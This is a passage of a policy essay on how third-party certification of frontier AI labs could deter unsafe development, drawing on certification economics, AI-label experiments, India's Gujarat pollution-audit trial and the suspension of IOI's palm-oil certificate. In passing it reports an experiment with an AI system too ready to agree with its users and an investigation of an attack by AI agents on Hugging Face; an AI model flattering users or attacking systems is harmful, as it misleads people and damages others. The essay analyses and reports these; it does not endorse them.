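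The least realistic assumption for frontier AI is that buyers always discover a false certificate. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of discovering it, the certifier would need ten times as much future income to refuse the bribe, and d would have to be above 0.98.

### What a monopoly certifier chooses to reveal

A monopoly certifier may be honest and still tell buyers very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) let the certifier choose how much of its findings to publish. He showed that, under a range of conditions, a monopolist does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum.

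Strausz's numbers can illustrate why. Suppose every seller has a certificate that reveals nothing about quality, and buyers assume that any product without one is worthless. A certified product then sells for the average quality, 0.5, so the certifier can charge every seller almost that much. This is about four times what it earns per seller by announcing exact quality. In Lizzeri's model, competition can lead to full disclosure, because a rival can attract the best sellers by offering a more detailed certificate.

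In Lizzeri's model, the product's quality is fixed, whereas a lab chooses how much to spend on safety. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) lets the seller choose quality. Sellers choose higher quality with a certifier than without one, but not as high as they would if buyers could see quality for themselves.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate looks much like the one that Lizzeri's monopolist would issue, even though many certifiers offer it. It has a single pass mark, and the audit findings stay confidential. This may be because the standard fixes what a certificate can show, so certifiers have to compete on other things, such as price, speed or leniency.

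### Shopping for a certifier that will say yes

Choosing a certifier for its leniency is called forum shopping. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, showed that a seller picks the most lenient certifier whose approval will still persuade buyers. A seller whose product looks doubtful therefore needs a stricter certifier than one whose product already looks good.

Suppose buyers want at least an 80% chance that a lab is safe. A lenient certifier passes every safe lab and half of the unsafe ones, while a strict certifier passes every safe lab but only a tenth of the unsafe ones. If 70% of established labs are safe, then 82% of those that pass the lenient test are safe, which is enough for buyers. If only 40% of new labs are safe, then 57% of those that pass the lenient test are safe, which is too low, but the strict test raises the figure to 87%. The labs with the best reputations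 therefore face the weakest checks. This result depends on buyers knowing how strict each certifier is. If they can't tell, every lab will choose the lenient one.

Forum shopping distorts results even when every certifier is honest. If each certifier has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe lab by mistake, and their mistakes are independent, a lab that can try five certifiers has a 67% chance of being certified by at least one. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008) studied sellers who apply first to a demanding certifier and go to an easier one if it turns them down, a strategy that works best when rejections stay secret.

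Bolton, Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, added the possibility that the certifier lies. In their model, a company that wants to sell bonds asks an agency for a rating and pays only if it likes the rating enough to publish it. The agency inflates the rating whenever the fee is larger than the damage it expects to its reputation. A good rating is worth more to the company when more investors take ratings at face value.

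Two results apply to AI. Competition between rating agencies can make matters worse, because a company can collect several ratings and publish the best. Agencies also exaggerate more in a boom, when fewer bonds default and exaggeration is less likely to be discovered. Frontier AI is in a boom now, and a lenient certifier could go unpunished for years. The model is a reason to have companies pay before they know the result and to make every rating public. California's SB 813 partly adopts the first idea by banning pay tied to results.

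### Paying for catches or paying for vigilance

If clients' fees give certifiers the wrong incentives, a government could pay them instead. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models regulatory markets, a proposal by Jack Clark of Anthropic and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. Under this proposal, the government sets safety targets, and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to show that they meet them.

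Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. A high-quality regulator catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, but its net profit before any government payment is −1. A low-quality regulator breaks even and catches nobody. The companies see which kind they face before they decide how safe to be. An unsafe company develops AI faster than a safe one, but if caught, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company.

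The government can pay the regulator in two ways. Under a bounty, the regulator receives 1.2 for catching unsafe behaviour. Under what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, the regulator always receives 1.2 but has to return it if the government discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows the regulator's profit in each case.

| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
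|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, a low-quality regulator earns more than a high-quality one in every row. A high-quality regulator deters companies from misbehaving, so it has no one to catch and no income. With the vigilant incentive, a high-quality regulator earns more in the bottom row, where its effort changes what companies do.

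Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy their most successful peers. Under bounties, regulators stopped investing and companies behaved as if there were no regulators. Under vigilant incentives, many regulators invested and companies became safer, but some regulators still went back to not investing. When companies are safe out of habit, as in the top row, a regulator earns more by cutting its testing, and companies eventually notice.

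A voluntary certifier is in a weaker position than these regulators. Companies in the model must have a regulator, which can slow them down, but a lab that loses a voluntary certificate can keep working at full speed. The vigilant incentive also depends on a government that can find what the regulator missed.

The model helps explain why guaranteed funding is not enough. A flat payment goes to good and bad regulators alike, so it gives neither a reason to invest in better tests. The same applies to a certifier whose fee doesn't depend on how thoroughly it examines a lab.

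### Whether the threat of losing a licence keeps verifiers strict

Most current proposals let the developer choose and pay its verifier, a licensed private assessor called an independent verification organization (IVO), and rely on the licence to keep the verifier honest. Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets work this way, and Dean Ball, a policy writer, favours a similar system that he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a non-profit led by Andrew Freedman, has turned the idea into model legislation. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, developers opt in to earn "a trusted signal" and more legal certainty.

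Supporters argue that private experts understand the technology better than officials and that competition will push them to improve their tests. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball doubts that policymakers could design good safety standards for frontier models at this stage. An IVO that passes unsafe systems would lose its licence and therefore all its clients.

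In the 1/n example, losing a licence has the same effect as a scandal, but it can happen before anyone is hurt. A verifier with five equal clients would withdraw a bad certificate if it saw more than a 20% chance that the state would catch it being lenient and revoke its licence. The state could re-examine a sample of the verifier's decisions without writing the safety tests itself, if it could recognise a bad decision.

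Gabriel Weil, a law professor, doubts that the government could police verifiers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the Institute for Law & AI republished in August, Weil (2026) argues that policing them takes technical expertise and the independence to resist powerful companies. If the government had both, he writes, there would be much less reason to hand verification to private firms. His objection seems too strong on expertise, because checking a sample takes fewer experts than assessing every model. It is stronger on independence, because a state that is reluctant to confront a large lab may be just as reluctant to punish the verifier that cleared it.

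Revoking a licence may also be impractical when there are few verifiers. Scholl points out that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few would remain. Connecticut's pilot allows at most five IVOs, so revoking one licence could remove a fifth of the market. A verifier that knows this will take the threat of revocation less seriously.

Both critics compare IVOs to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to another. Like IVOs, the agencies had government approval. In Scholl's account, they acted rationally, because strictness would have lost them market share at once, while any penalty for leniency was about a decade away and too small to threaten their survival. At a d of 0.9, a penalty ten years away counts for only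 35% of its size.

Fathom's supporters often compare verification to crash tests, as one does in the Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. Weil thinks this kind of private testing works when the buyer is the person at risk. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical goods, and UL stays strict because shoppers don't want their homes to burn down. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people other than the buyer, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Scholl adds that some buyers might even prefer a model from a lightly checked developer, if they took the light checking as a sign that the developer had concentrated on features.

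Evaluators already show signs of the pressure that worries the critics. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new auditing laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have admitted to being careful because they want the labs to let them back in (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An evaluator that relies on such gifts could lose them by offending the lab, though this doesn't show that METR held anything back.

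Weil wrote in July that SB 813 had failed, but California's governor signed it in September, as CBS News reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The state will now have to decide how closely to supervise the verifiers it approves.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

**Random assignment** would stop labs from picking a lenient certifier. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition meant to produce better tests, since a certifier with better methods would win no extra work. The body assigning certifiers could address this by giving more work to those whose past judgments had held up. It would have to reward correct findings of compliance as well as correct findings of breach, because Bova and colleagues warn that rating certifiers by how many breaches they catch works like a bounty.

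**Pooled funding** would stop a certifier from losing income when it withdraws a certificate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio. A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat, which the next section describes, tested a similar combination of pooled funding and assigned auditors.

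Pooled funding has two problems. First, it resembles the flat payment in Bova's model, so the clearinghouse would need to take money back from auditors who miss serious faults. Second, participation is voluntary, so a lab that dislikes its auditor can leave. Labs would then leave instead of shopping for a lenient auditor, and the scheme would keep only those that expect to pass or would lose a lot by leaving.

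Stahl and Strausz (2017) found a drawback to making buyers pay for certification, even though buyers want to know the truth. Buyers can learn something about a product from a missing certificate only when sellers pay, because a seller with a good product would probably have bought one.

Weil would rely on **insurers with capital at risk**. He would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer who judged a lab too leniently would pay the claims. He notes that fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894, and that car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars. An insurer also has a reason to keep monitoring a lab after selling it a policy, and can demand repairs as a condition of cover.

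The main weakness is that an insurer's losses are limited. If a policy pays at most $10 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion accident costs the insurer $10 million on average and the public $1 billion. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks and wants public oversight of those, although he expects many precautions to reduce both extreme and insurable risks.

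Insurers may also struggle with ordinary risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers often cannot see which models a customer uses or whether the customer's safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers priced the risk without learning to verify their customers' security. An insurer of AI labs would need the same access and expertise as a good certifier.

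**A single industry-funded body** would leave labs no other certifier. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under government supervision. All frontier developers would have to belong. A levy on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so no lab could threaten its budget by leaving. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, and the supervising agency could punish the body for failing to enforce its rules. Thomas also expects labs to want their rivals inspected.

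Having a single certifier comes closest to what Strausz's model recommends, because one body holds the whole reputation and cannot lose a client to a more lenient competitor. It also has the weakness Lizzeri found in monopolies, so the law would have to specify what the body must publish. If the labs captured the certifier, a worried buyer would have no stricter one to use.

Thomas's full plan would replace the voluntary regime with compulsory membership and rules that have the force of law. He suggests a voluntary first stage, in which developers form the body themselves and the federal government buys AI only from developers that follow the body's standards. A lab could still leave during that stage, and its decision would depend largely on how much it valued government contracts.

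## Experiments and surveys: do buyers reward a certificate and punish its loss?

The models so far assume values for b, what a certificate is worth to a lab each year, and p, the chance that a breach leads to withdrawal. Researchers have some evidence on both. Experiments with AI labels test whether people prefer certified systems, which bears on b. A field trial in India changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories, which bears on p.

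### Certified systems get higher ratings

In an early test, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed a sample of 302 people that matched the Swiss population by age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or a loan decision) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate for digital services, and asked people to repeat the ratings as if the AI had earned it.

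In the high-stakes cases, average trust rose from 49 to 58 and willingness to use from 53 to 61. In the low-stakes cases, trust rose from 67 to 73 and willingness to use from 72 to 76. But the survey had no control group. Everyone gave ratings before and after hearing about the label, so some of the rise may come from people who guessed that the researchers expected an increase.

Three experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoid this problem because different people rated the system with and without a label. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that screens applicants with a fictional AI system called MyJob. They rated statements such as "I will use AI systems like MyJob in the future" from 1 to 7. In the third, some rated MyJob and others rated MyMusic, which recommends songs.

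| Experiment | Participants | Rise in willingness to use | As a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss survey, low stakes | 302 | 4.6 points (0–100) | 5% |
| Swiss survey, high stakes | 302 | 8.4 points (0–100) | 8% |
| MyJob, first experiment | 128 | 1.10 points (1–7) | 18% |
| MyJob, second experiment, simple label | 232 in all | 2.21 points (1–7) | 37% |
| MyJob, second experiment, detailed label | 232 in all | 2.46 points (1–7) | 41% |
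| MyJob and MyMusic, third experiment | 846 | 0.64 points (1–7) | 11% |

The effects are smallest in the two samples that resemble a national population, the Swiss sample and the third experiment's 846 participants, recruited to represent the United Kingdom. For the first two MyJob experiments, the researchers recruited people through social media and direct messages. Most of those participants lived in Germany, and their average age was 28. The effects of 37% and 41% are therefore probably much too high for the general public.

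The Swiss participants responded more strongly to a label in high-stakes cases, while the British participants responded about equally to a label on a hiring system and one on a music recommender. This matters for frontier labs, whose certificates are supposed to concern serious dangers. If people respond the same way to any official-looking mark, a certificate for trivial precautions could earn a lab as much as one for demanding ones.

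The detailed label in the second experiment, which listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, raised trust by about half a point more than the simple one. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is closer to the simple label because it has a single pass mark and confidential findings.

### Why some experiments find nothing

Other studies have found weaker effects or none. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that AI seals generally did not change people's trust in a system, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. *Explained or Certified?*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI of a study with 436 participants, also reports that AI seals had no effect on trust. The literature review in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a paper on automated investment advice, calls the evidence on labels mixed.

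The issuer's reputation may explain part of the disagreement. De Almeida's team told participants that a foundation specialising in AI trustworthiness had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. Real buyers would have to find out for themselves who issued a certificate and how the system was checked, and many have never heard of AIUC or of ANAB, which accredits certifiers. People interviewed by Scharowski's team before the Swiss survey wanted the certifier to have no financial ties to the companies it certified. Few certifiers of frontier labs would meet that condition, since the labs choose and pay them.

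A second explanation is that labels help only where trust is low. The same robo-advisor paper describes a "trust tipping point", above which a label adds nothing. If so, a certificate would help an unknown or distrusted lab most, and a lab with a strong reputation could lose one without much harm. Similarly, in Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping, the best-regarded sellers need the least certification.

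### An uncertified system next to a certified one

The third MyJob experiment also comes close to testing the loss of a certificate. Each participant rated two systems. In one group, the first system had a label and the second did not, while in the other group neither system had one. The researchers told participants explicitly that an unlabelled system "has not received a certification label", so participants did not have to notice for themselves that a logo was missing.

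The first system scored 3.40 for willingness to use without a label and 4.04 with one. The second system, which never had a label, scored 3.32 when the first had none and 3.03 when the first had one. These figures imply that a label widens the gap between a certified system and an uncertified one by about 0.93 points. Nearly a third of that increase comes from the uncertified system looking worse by comparison.

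This supports the expectation from the five-lab example that a lab would suffer more from losing its certificate if its rivals kept theirs. But the comparison effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It arose because people doubted the unlabelled system's competence and reliability. De Almeida and colleagues found no significant change in whether people thought the system cared about them. The two systems also did different jobs, such as screening job applicants and university applicants, so they did not compete for the same customers.

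The unlabelled system resembles Lab A from the first section, which never applied for a certificate. A withdrawal for cause, like Lab C's, should alarm people more, but these ratings don't measure how much more.

However, explicit bad news about an AI system can have little effect on its users. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that was too ready to agree with its users. Some participants saw no label, and others saw one of three warnings of increasing severity. The two stronger warnings lowered people's stated likelihood of returning to the system by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. A drop of 0.15 puts the average person who saw the warning at about the 44th percentile of those who saw no label. The warnings had little effect on how far people followed the system's advice.

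A warning of this kind is more direct than a withdrawn certificate because it describes the fault and appears where people use the product. If such a warning barely changes whether people plan to return, a withdrawal recorded only in a certifier's files seems unlikely to make many of them stop using the product. But a warning about flattery may worry people less than one about cyberattacks or biological weapons would.

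### What people say and what they would pay

Surveys suggest strong demand for certified AI. Of the Swiss participants, 81% preferred to use an AI with a label and only 6% preferred one without. 71% also said a label would make them more willing to accept an AI's decisions or recommendations. A 2020 study cited in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* found that about 71% of investors who had used a robo-advisor considered professional designations or certification very important when looking for a financial adviser.

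Many people also distrust AI, and a certificate could relieve some of that distrust. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* summarises a survey by the university and the accounting firm KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Over half were unwilling to trust AI. Many of them may use it anyway, and those whose employer supplies an AI assistant or whose bank uses AI to screen loans don't get to choose the model.

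These answers probably overstate what people would pay, for several reasons:

- **Saying yes is free.** The Swiss question offered a label at no extra cost. A buyer who prefers a certified model, other things equal, may still choose an uncertified one that is 10% cheaper or better at writing code.
- **The question draws attention to the label.** Participants read an explanation of the certificate moments before giving their ratings. A customer comparing AI models looks at price, speed and ability, and may never ask about certificates.
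- **People like to give a responsible answer.** Few want to tell a researcher that they don't care about safety.
- **Participants know that the label is real.** Amtivo's *Britain's trust problem*, published by a certification firm with an interest in the subject, reports that 7 in 10 people in Britain have never checked whether a trust mark is genuine or wouldn't know how to.

Scharowski's team defend their method by citing earlier proposals that people behave in such scenarios much as they do in real life. That may hold for the direction of the effect, but a scenario without prices cannot show how much anyone would pay. Ratings could also understate a certificate's effect on behavior. The subtitle of the robo-advisor paper raises the possibility that formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets its specification, is irrelevant to people's stated trust "yet decisive for investment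 behavior". A certificate could similarly leave people's feelings about a lab unchanged and still settle a close choice between two suppliers.

The strength of the deterrent depends heavily on the size of the gap. Suppose a lab has sales of $20 billion a year, half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, and a certificate raises sales by 1%. Then b is $100 million. Under the earlier assumptions (d = 0.9, p = 0.2, a permanent loss and no one-off gain), the lab stays compliant only if compliance costs less than about $64 million a year. If the certificate raised sales by 5%, the limit would be about $320 million. An 8-point rise in stated willingness to use is compatible with a 1% increase in sales, a 5% increase or no increase.

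Business buyers could behave differently from the people in these experiments, who rated AI as private individuals. A purchasing department can require a certificate, which rules out any supplier without one, however good its product is. It can also ask the certifier whether a certificate is still valid. But a company that has built its software around one lab's model would have to pay a lot to switch, and might accept a promise to fix the fault instead. Large customers can be worth millions of dollars each, so the choices of a few hundred purchasing managers would be better evidence about b than the opinions of thousands of consumers.

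Consumers may also worry about different dangers than labs do. In the Swiss interviews, people worried mainly about who could see their data, where it was stored and whether anyone would misuse it. In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. A certificate that covered data protection and ignored catastrophic misuse might satisfy more customers than one that did the reverse.

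### The Gujarat trial of who pays the auditor

The evidence on how auditors behave is much better. The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as AI labs do, until a two-year trial tested an alternative. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

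The trial covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor, and the plant could not replace it.
- **Central payment.** The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a common fund.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges that never audited these plants made unannounced visits and measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
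- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

Auditors under the old system reported that 73% of plants emitted particulate matter, a form of air pollution, at 75% to 100% of the legal limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

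The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. So the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

A rough estimate, which assumes that auditors rarely invented violations, is that they disclosed about a third of them under the old system and more than four-fifths under the new one. Under the old system, 44% of back-check readings broke the limit, but only about 16% of audit readings did. Under the new system, about 39% of back-check readings and 33% of audit readings broke it. If the rest of enforcement stayed the same, a similar improvement among AI certifiers would multiply p by about 2.5. In the earlier model with weak detection (p = 0.05) and a permanent loss, the benefit needed for compliance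 would fall from 3.22c to about 1.9c.

### Honest reports worked only where penalties followed

About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution accounted for most of the reduction, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

But the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, because they faced the harshest penalties. The regulator rarely issued a closure warning or cut off the power when a plant was slightly over the limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. Duflo and colleagues conclude that plants cleaned up when the penalties following an honest report would cost them more than cutting pollution.

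A voluntary certifier cannot cut off a lab's electricity, so reforming the certifier would raise p but would not make a lab comply if its b is too small. If nobody acted on withdrawn certificates, a lab would have no more reason to comply than before, even if the certifier reported every breach.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show whether central payment would work alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay without monitoring would have changed much, because auditors could have taken the money without reporting more accurately. Pay for accuracy seems to have helped. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began, although this comparison was not randomised. The payment resembled Bova and colleagues' vigilant incentive more than a bounty, since an auditor earned it by matching the back-check, whether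 or not the plant was in breach. Checking auditors' work may be the most important part, and a clearinghouse for AI audits that only pooled fees and assigned auditors would leave it out.

### From 473 factories to five labs

Several features of Gujarat would be hard to reproduce in a voluntary scheme for frontier labs.

A lab can leave a voluntary certification scheme. Gujarat's plants were legally required to submit an audit, but about 30% submitted none each year, some claiming they were not eligible. Duflo and colleagues suspect that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were among those that stayed away. If polluters avoid an audit even when they can lose their electricity for skipping it, a lab that expects to fail a voluntary audit will have little trouble avoiding it.

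Safety is also harder to re-measure than pollution. Two teams with the same equipment should find similar amounts of sulphur dioxide in the same chimney, but they may disagree in good faith about whether a lab's safeguards are adequate. An auditor whose pay depends on matching a second team's judgement therefore has a reason to give the conventional answer. Back-checks would work better for the parts of an audit that someone else can repeat. For example, a second assessor could rerun a fifth of a lab's safety tests on the same version of the model, if the lab kept that version available.

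A lab might also gain far more from a false report than a plant could. The plant saved only on pollution control and penalties, while a lab might gain hundreds of millions of dollars from an early release. The lab could also offer an auditor later consulting work worth far more than any bonus for accuracy. Randomly assigning auditors helps prevent this only if they are barred from working for the lab afterwards.

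There are also far fewer frontier labs than plants. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, so the researchers could spread the work and compare the firms' accuracy. If only two or three certifiers could assess a frontier model, a lab would soon know them all, and each certifier could expect to work with the same lab again. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to protect, but add that recent American history suggests reputation is not enough without government oversight.

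For the same reason, nobody could repeat the trial on frontier labs and get a clear answer. If researchers randomly gave two of five labs a new kind of auditor, those two would end up with the best safety records one time in ten by chance alone.

### Testing a withdrawal directly

There are enough buyers for a proper experiment, though too few labs. Researchers could recruit purchasing managers and ask them to choose between AI suppliers that differ in price, ability and certificate status. One group would learn that a supplier had never held a certificate, another that its certificate had lapsed, and a third that the certifier had withdrawn it for cause. Varying the price would show how large a discount the supplier needed to keep the contract, which roughly measures b. The researchers could make some of the choices binding, with real money spent on subscriptions, to bring the answers closer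 to actual behaviour.

Such an experiment could also test whether buyers react when they have to find out about the withdrawal themselves. If 50% of buyers would leave after learning of it, but only 10% ever check, the lab would lose about 5% of its customers instead of the 50% it would lose if everyone were told.

It would still miss reactions that build up over months, as rivals' sales staff spread the news, the lab offers discounts and explanations, and customers wait to see what others do. Those reactions show up only in real markets, such as online marketplaces where sellers have lost a platform's badge, and in how AI customers responded to safety incidents.

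## Studies of certificates in other industries: what loss cost and whether members behaved better

Palm-oil growers, online sellers, chemical plants and hospitals have held voluntary certificates for years, and some have lost them. Their experience gives a rough idea of what a loss costs and shows whether certified firms behave better than uncertified ones. The earlier models predict better behavior only when members have enough to lose.

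### Why IOI lost its palm-oil certificate

IOI Corporation is a Malaysian company that grows oil palms and refines the oil for makers of food, soap and cosmetics. It helped found the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), an industry association whose standards are meant to prevent rainforest destruction and social conflict.

In April 2015 Aidenvironment, an environmental consultancy, complained to RSPO about three IOI subsidiaries in Ketapang, in Indonesian Borneo. According to Footprint's *Opening shots in a palm oil war*, the complaint concerned illegal planting on deep peat, planting on unlicensed land and the destruction of areas with high conservation value. Almost a year later, RSPO (2016) told its members that IOI had breached two RSPO principles and that it had suspended the whole group's certificates from 1 April 2016. According to RepRisk's *IOI Group* (2016), the principles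 cover obeying the law and developing new plantations responsibly. The credit-rating agency Moody's noted that this was IOI's second suspension in five years.

RSPO suspended the certification of the entire IOI group, although the estates at fault produced about 2% of its crude palm oil, according to The Sun's *RSPO suspension of IOI Group's certification lifted* (2016). Mongabay (2016) reports that IOI unsuccessfully asked RSPO to spare its refineries to avoid disrupting customers' supplies. IOI could still sell its oil as ordinary palm oil. RSPO's *Suspension of IOI Group's Certification* (2016) also allowed customers who had bought certificates from IOI before 4 April to keep making sustainability claims based on them.

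### A small premium and some very large customers

IOI first told investors that the suspension would hardly matter. It expected to lose only the premium that buyers pay for certified oil, which was less than 0.5% of its revenue. An analyst quoted in The Sun's *IOI Corp shares down marginally on RSPO certification concerns* (2016) put this premium at about 60 million ringgit (roughly $15 million), or about 4% of the earnings he forecast for the year. The Edge Financial Daily (2016) reported that an analyst at the bank CIMB thought a year-long suspension could cut the next year's net profit by up to 7%.

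Neither estimate allowed for customers who would stop buying from IOI altogether. Several large ones did.

| When (2016) | Buyer | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Kellogg | Moved 67% of the volume it bought from IOI to other suppliers |
| 31 March | Unilever | Announced that it would end its contracts over about three months |
| April | Mars | Refused to buy from IOI during the suspension |
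| End of May | Nestlé | Gave IOI no new business and planned to end existing contracts by 31 August |
| July | Cargill | Suspended new business |

By July, 27 firms had dropped IOI or ruled it out as a supplier, according to a campaign consultancy's list cited in FoodNavigator's *Cargill suspends business with IOI following RSPO fallout* (2016). IOI had more than 300 customers, so most did not leave publicly. But the list included some of the world's best-known food brands and Unilever, one of the largest buyers of palm oil.

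Unilever, Kellogg and Mars had publicly promised to remove deforestation from their supply chains. Unilever said the suspension put IOI in breach of Unilever's purchasing policy. After RSPO's ruling, buyers with such a policy didn't have to judge for themselves how bad the clearing in Ketapang was, and if they kept buying from IOI, they would have had to explain why to campaigners. In its forecast, IOI treated the certificate as a label that earned a slightly higher price, but its largest customers also required it as a condition of doing business.

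But Kellogg had started to leave in January, three months before the suspension, because of troubling reports about IOI's operations. Nestlé left almost two months after the suspension, having studied IOI's plan to fix the problems and found it too weak. Both were reacting at least partly to IOI's conduct, so the suspension wasn't the only reason customers left.

### What the share price shows

IOI's shares fell only slightly at first. On the morning of the first trading day after the suspension they fell by as much as 2.4%, but they closed 0.43% lower, at RM4.63. An index of plantation companies fell 0.18% that day, so about a quarter of a percentage point of the fall was specific to IOI. The Edge Malaysia put the company's market value that week at about RM30 billion.

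The larger fall in IOI's share price came later, as customers left and the company fought the suspension. By 11 May the price was RM4.19, about 10% below its level just before the suspension. IOI had lost roughly RM3 billion in market value, or 50 times the annual premium it had said was all it would lose. The Star (2016) reported on 13 May that Maybank's analysts thought investors had overreacted.

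Other estimates of the fall range from about 7%, in RepRisk's case study, to 15%, a campaigner's figure from July. The 15% looks too high. IOI's shares never fell below RM4.21 in the 12 months from July 2016, so a 15% drop would need a starting price of about RM4.95, but the price on the eve of the suspension was only RM4.65. Some investors may have sold in March, when RSPO's panel reached its decision.

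The longer-term figures all include the effect of other news, such as changes in palm-oil prices. The response to the end of the suspension is a little less affected because it took place in one day. When the news came out on 5 August, the shares rose by 5%, adding about RM1.4 billion to the company's value, more than twice IOI's net profit for the previous financial year. Investors evidently thought the certificate protected much more than a small premium.

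### The lawsuit and the way back

IOI first responded by challenging the suspension in a Zurich court in May 2016, arguing that the penalty was out of proportion to the complaint. More than 20 campaign groups then wrote to 100 brands and traders, urging them to cut ties with IOI at once. Mondelēz, the owner of Cadbury, publicly asked IOI to withdraw the case. IOI did so in June, less than two weeks later, and promised to adopt a stricter version of the RSPO standard.

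A frontier lab could also sue its certifier, and few certifiers could afford a long case against one. IOI's customers made suing unworkable for the company by making the lawsuit more damaging to it than the suspension. A certifier of AI labs would need some of the labs' customers to be willing to do the same.

RSPO lifted the suspension on 8 August, just over four months after it began. According to RSPO's *Update on the status of IOI Group's certification* (2016), IOI had met the panel's conditions but still had to submit quarterly progress reports. Independent experts would inspect the land, and RSPO could immediately suspend the company again if the inspectors found significant failures. Environmental groups quoted in Eco-Business' *Green groups slam RSPO restoration of IOI's certification* called the decision premature and "naive in the extreme".

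Some customers stayed away after the reinstatement. IOI's *Annual Report 2017* (2017) reports that campaign groups pressed them not to return until IOI had dealt with every demand. Many of these customers also bought under long contracts, which delayed the recovery. The loss therefore outlasted the suspension, which makes a short suspension a better deterrent than the earlier model implies, in which a lab regains all its customers on the day it regains its certificate.

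### The bill in IOI's accounts

The suspension barely shows in IOI's overall results. Pre-tax profit rose by 13% in the year to June 2017, mainly because palm oil sold for more. But IOI reported a lower profit in the unit that sold specialty oils and fats to food companies, and called the drop "fully attributable" to the business it lost through the suspension and the campaigns that followed. The unit's sales volume fell by about 2%, with the largest losses in Europe and North America. A refinery in Rotterdam also lost customers, and IOI halted new planting in Indonesia. By the end of the year, IOI had won back most of its lost customers.

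IOI didn't publish the total cost of the suspension. The underlying profit of its manufacturing arm, which includes the specialty business, fell by RM97 million, but IOI blamed this mostly on thinner refining margins and more expensive raw materials. The comparison also understates the damage somewhat, because the previous financial year included the first three months of the suspension.

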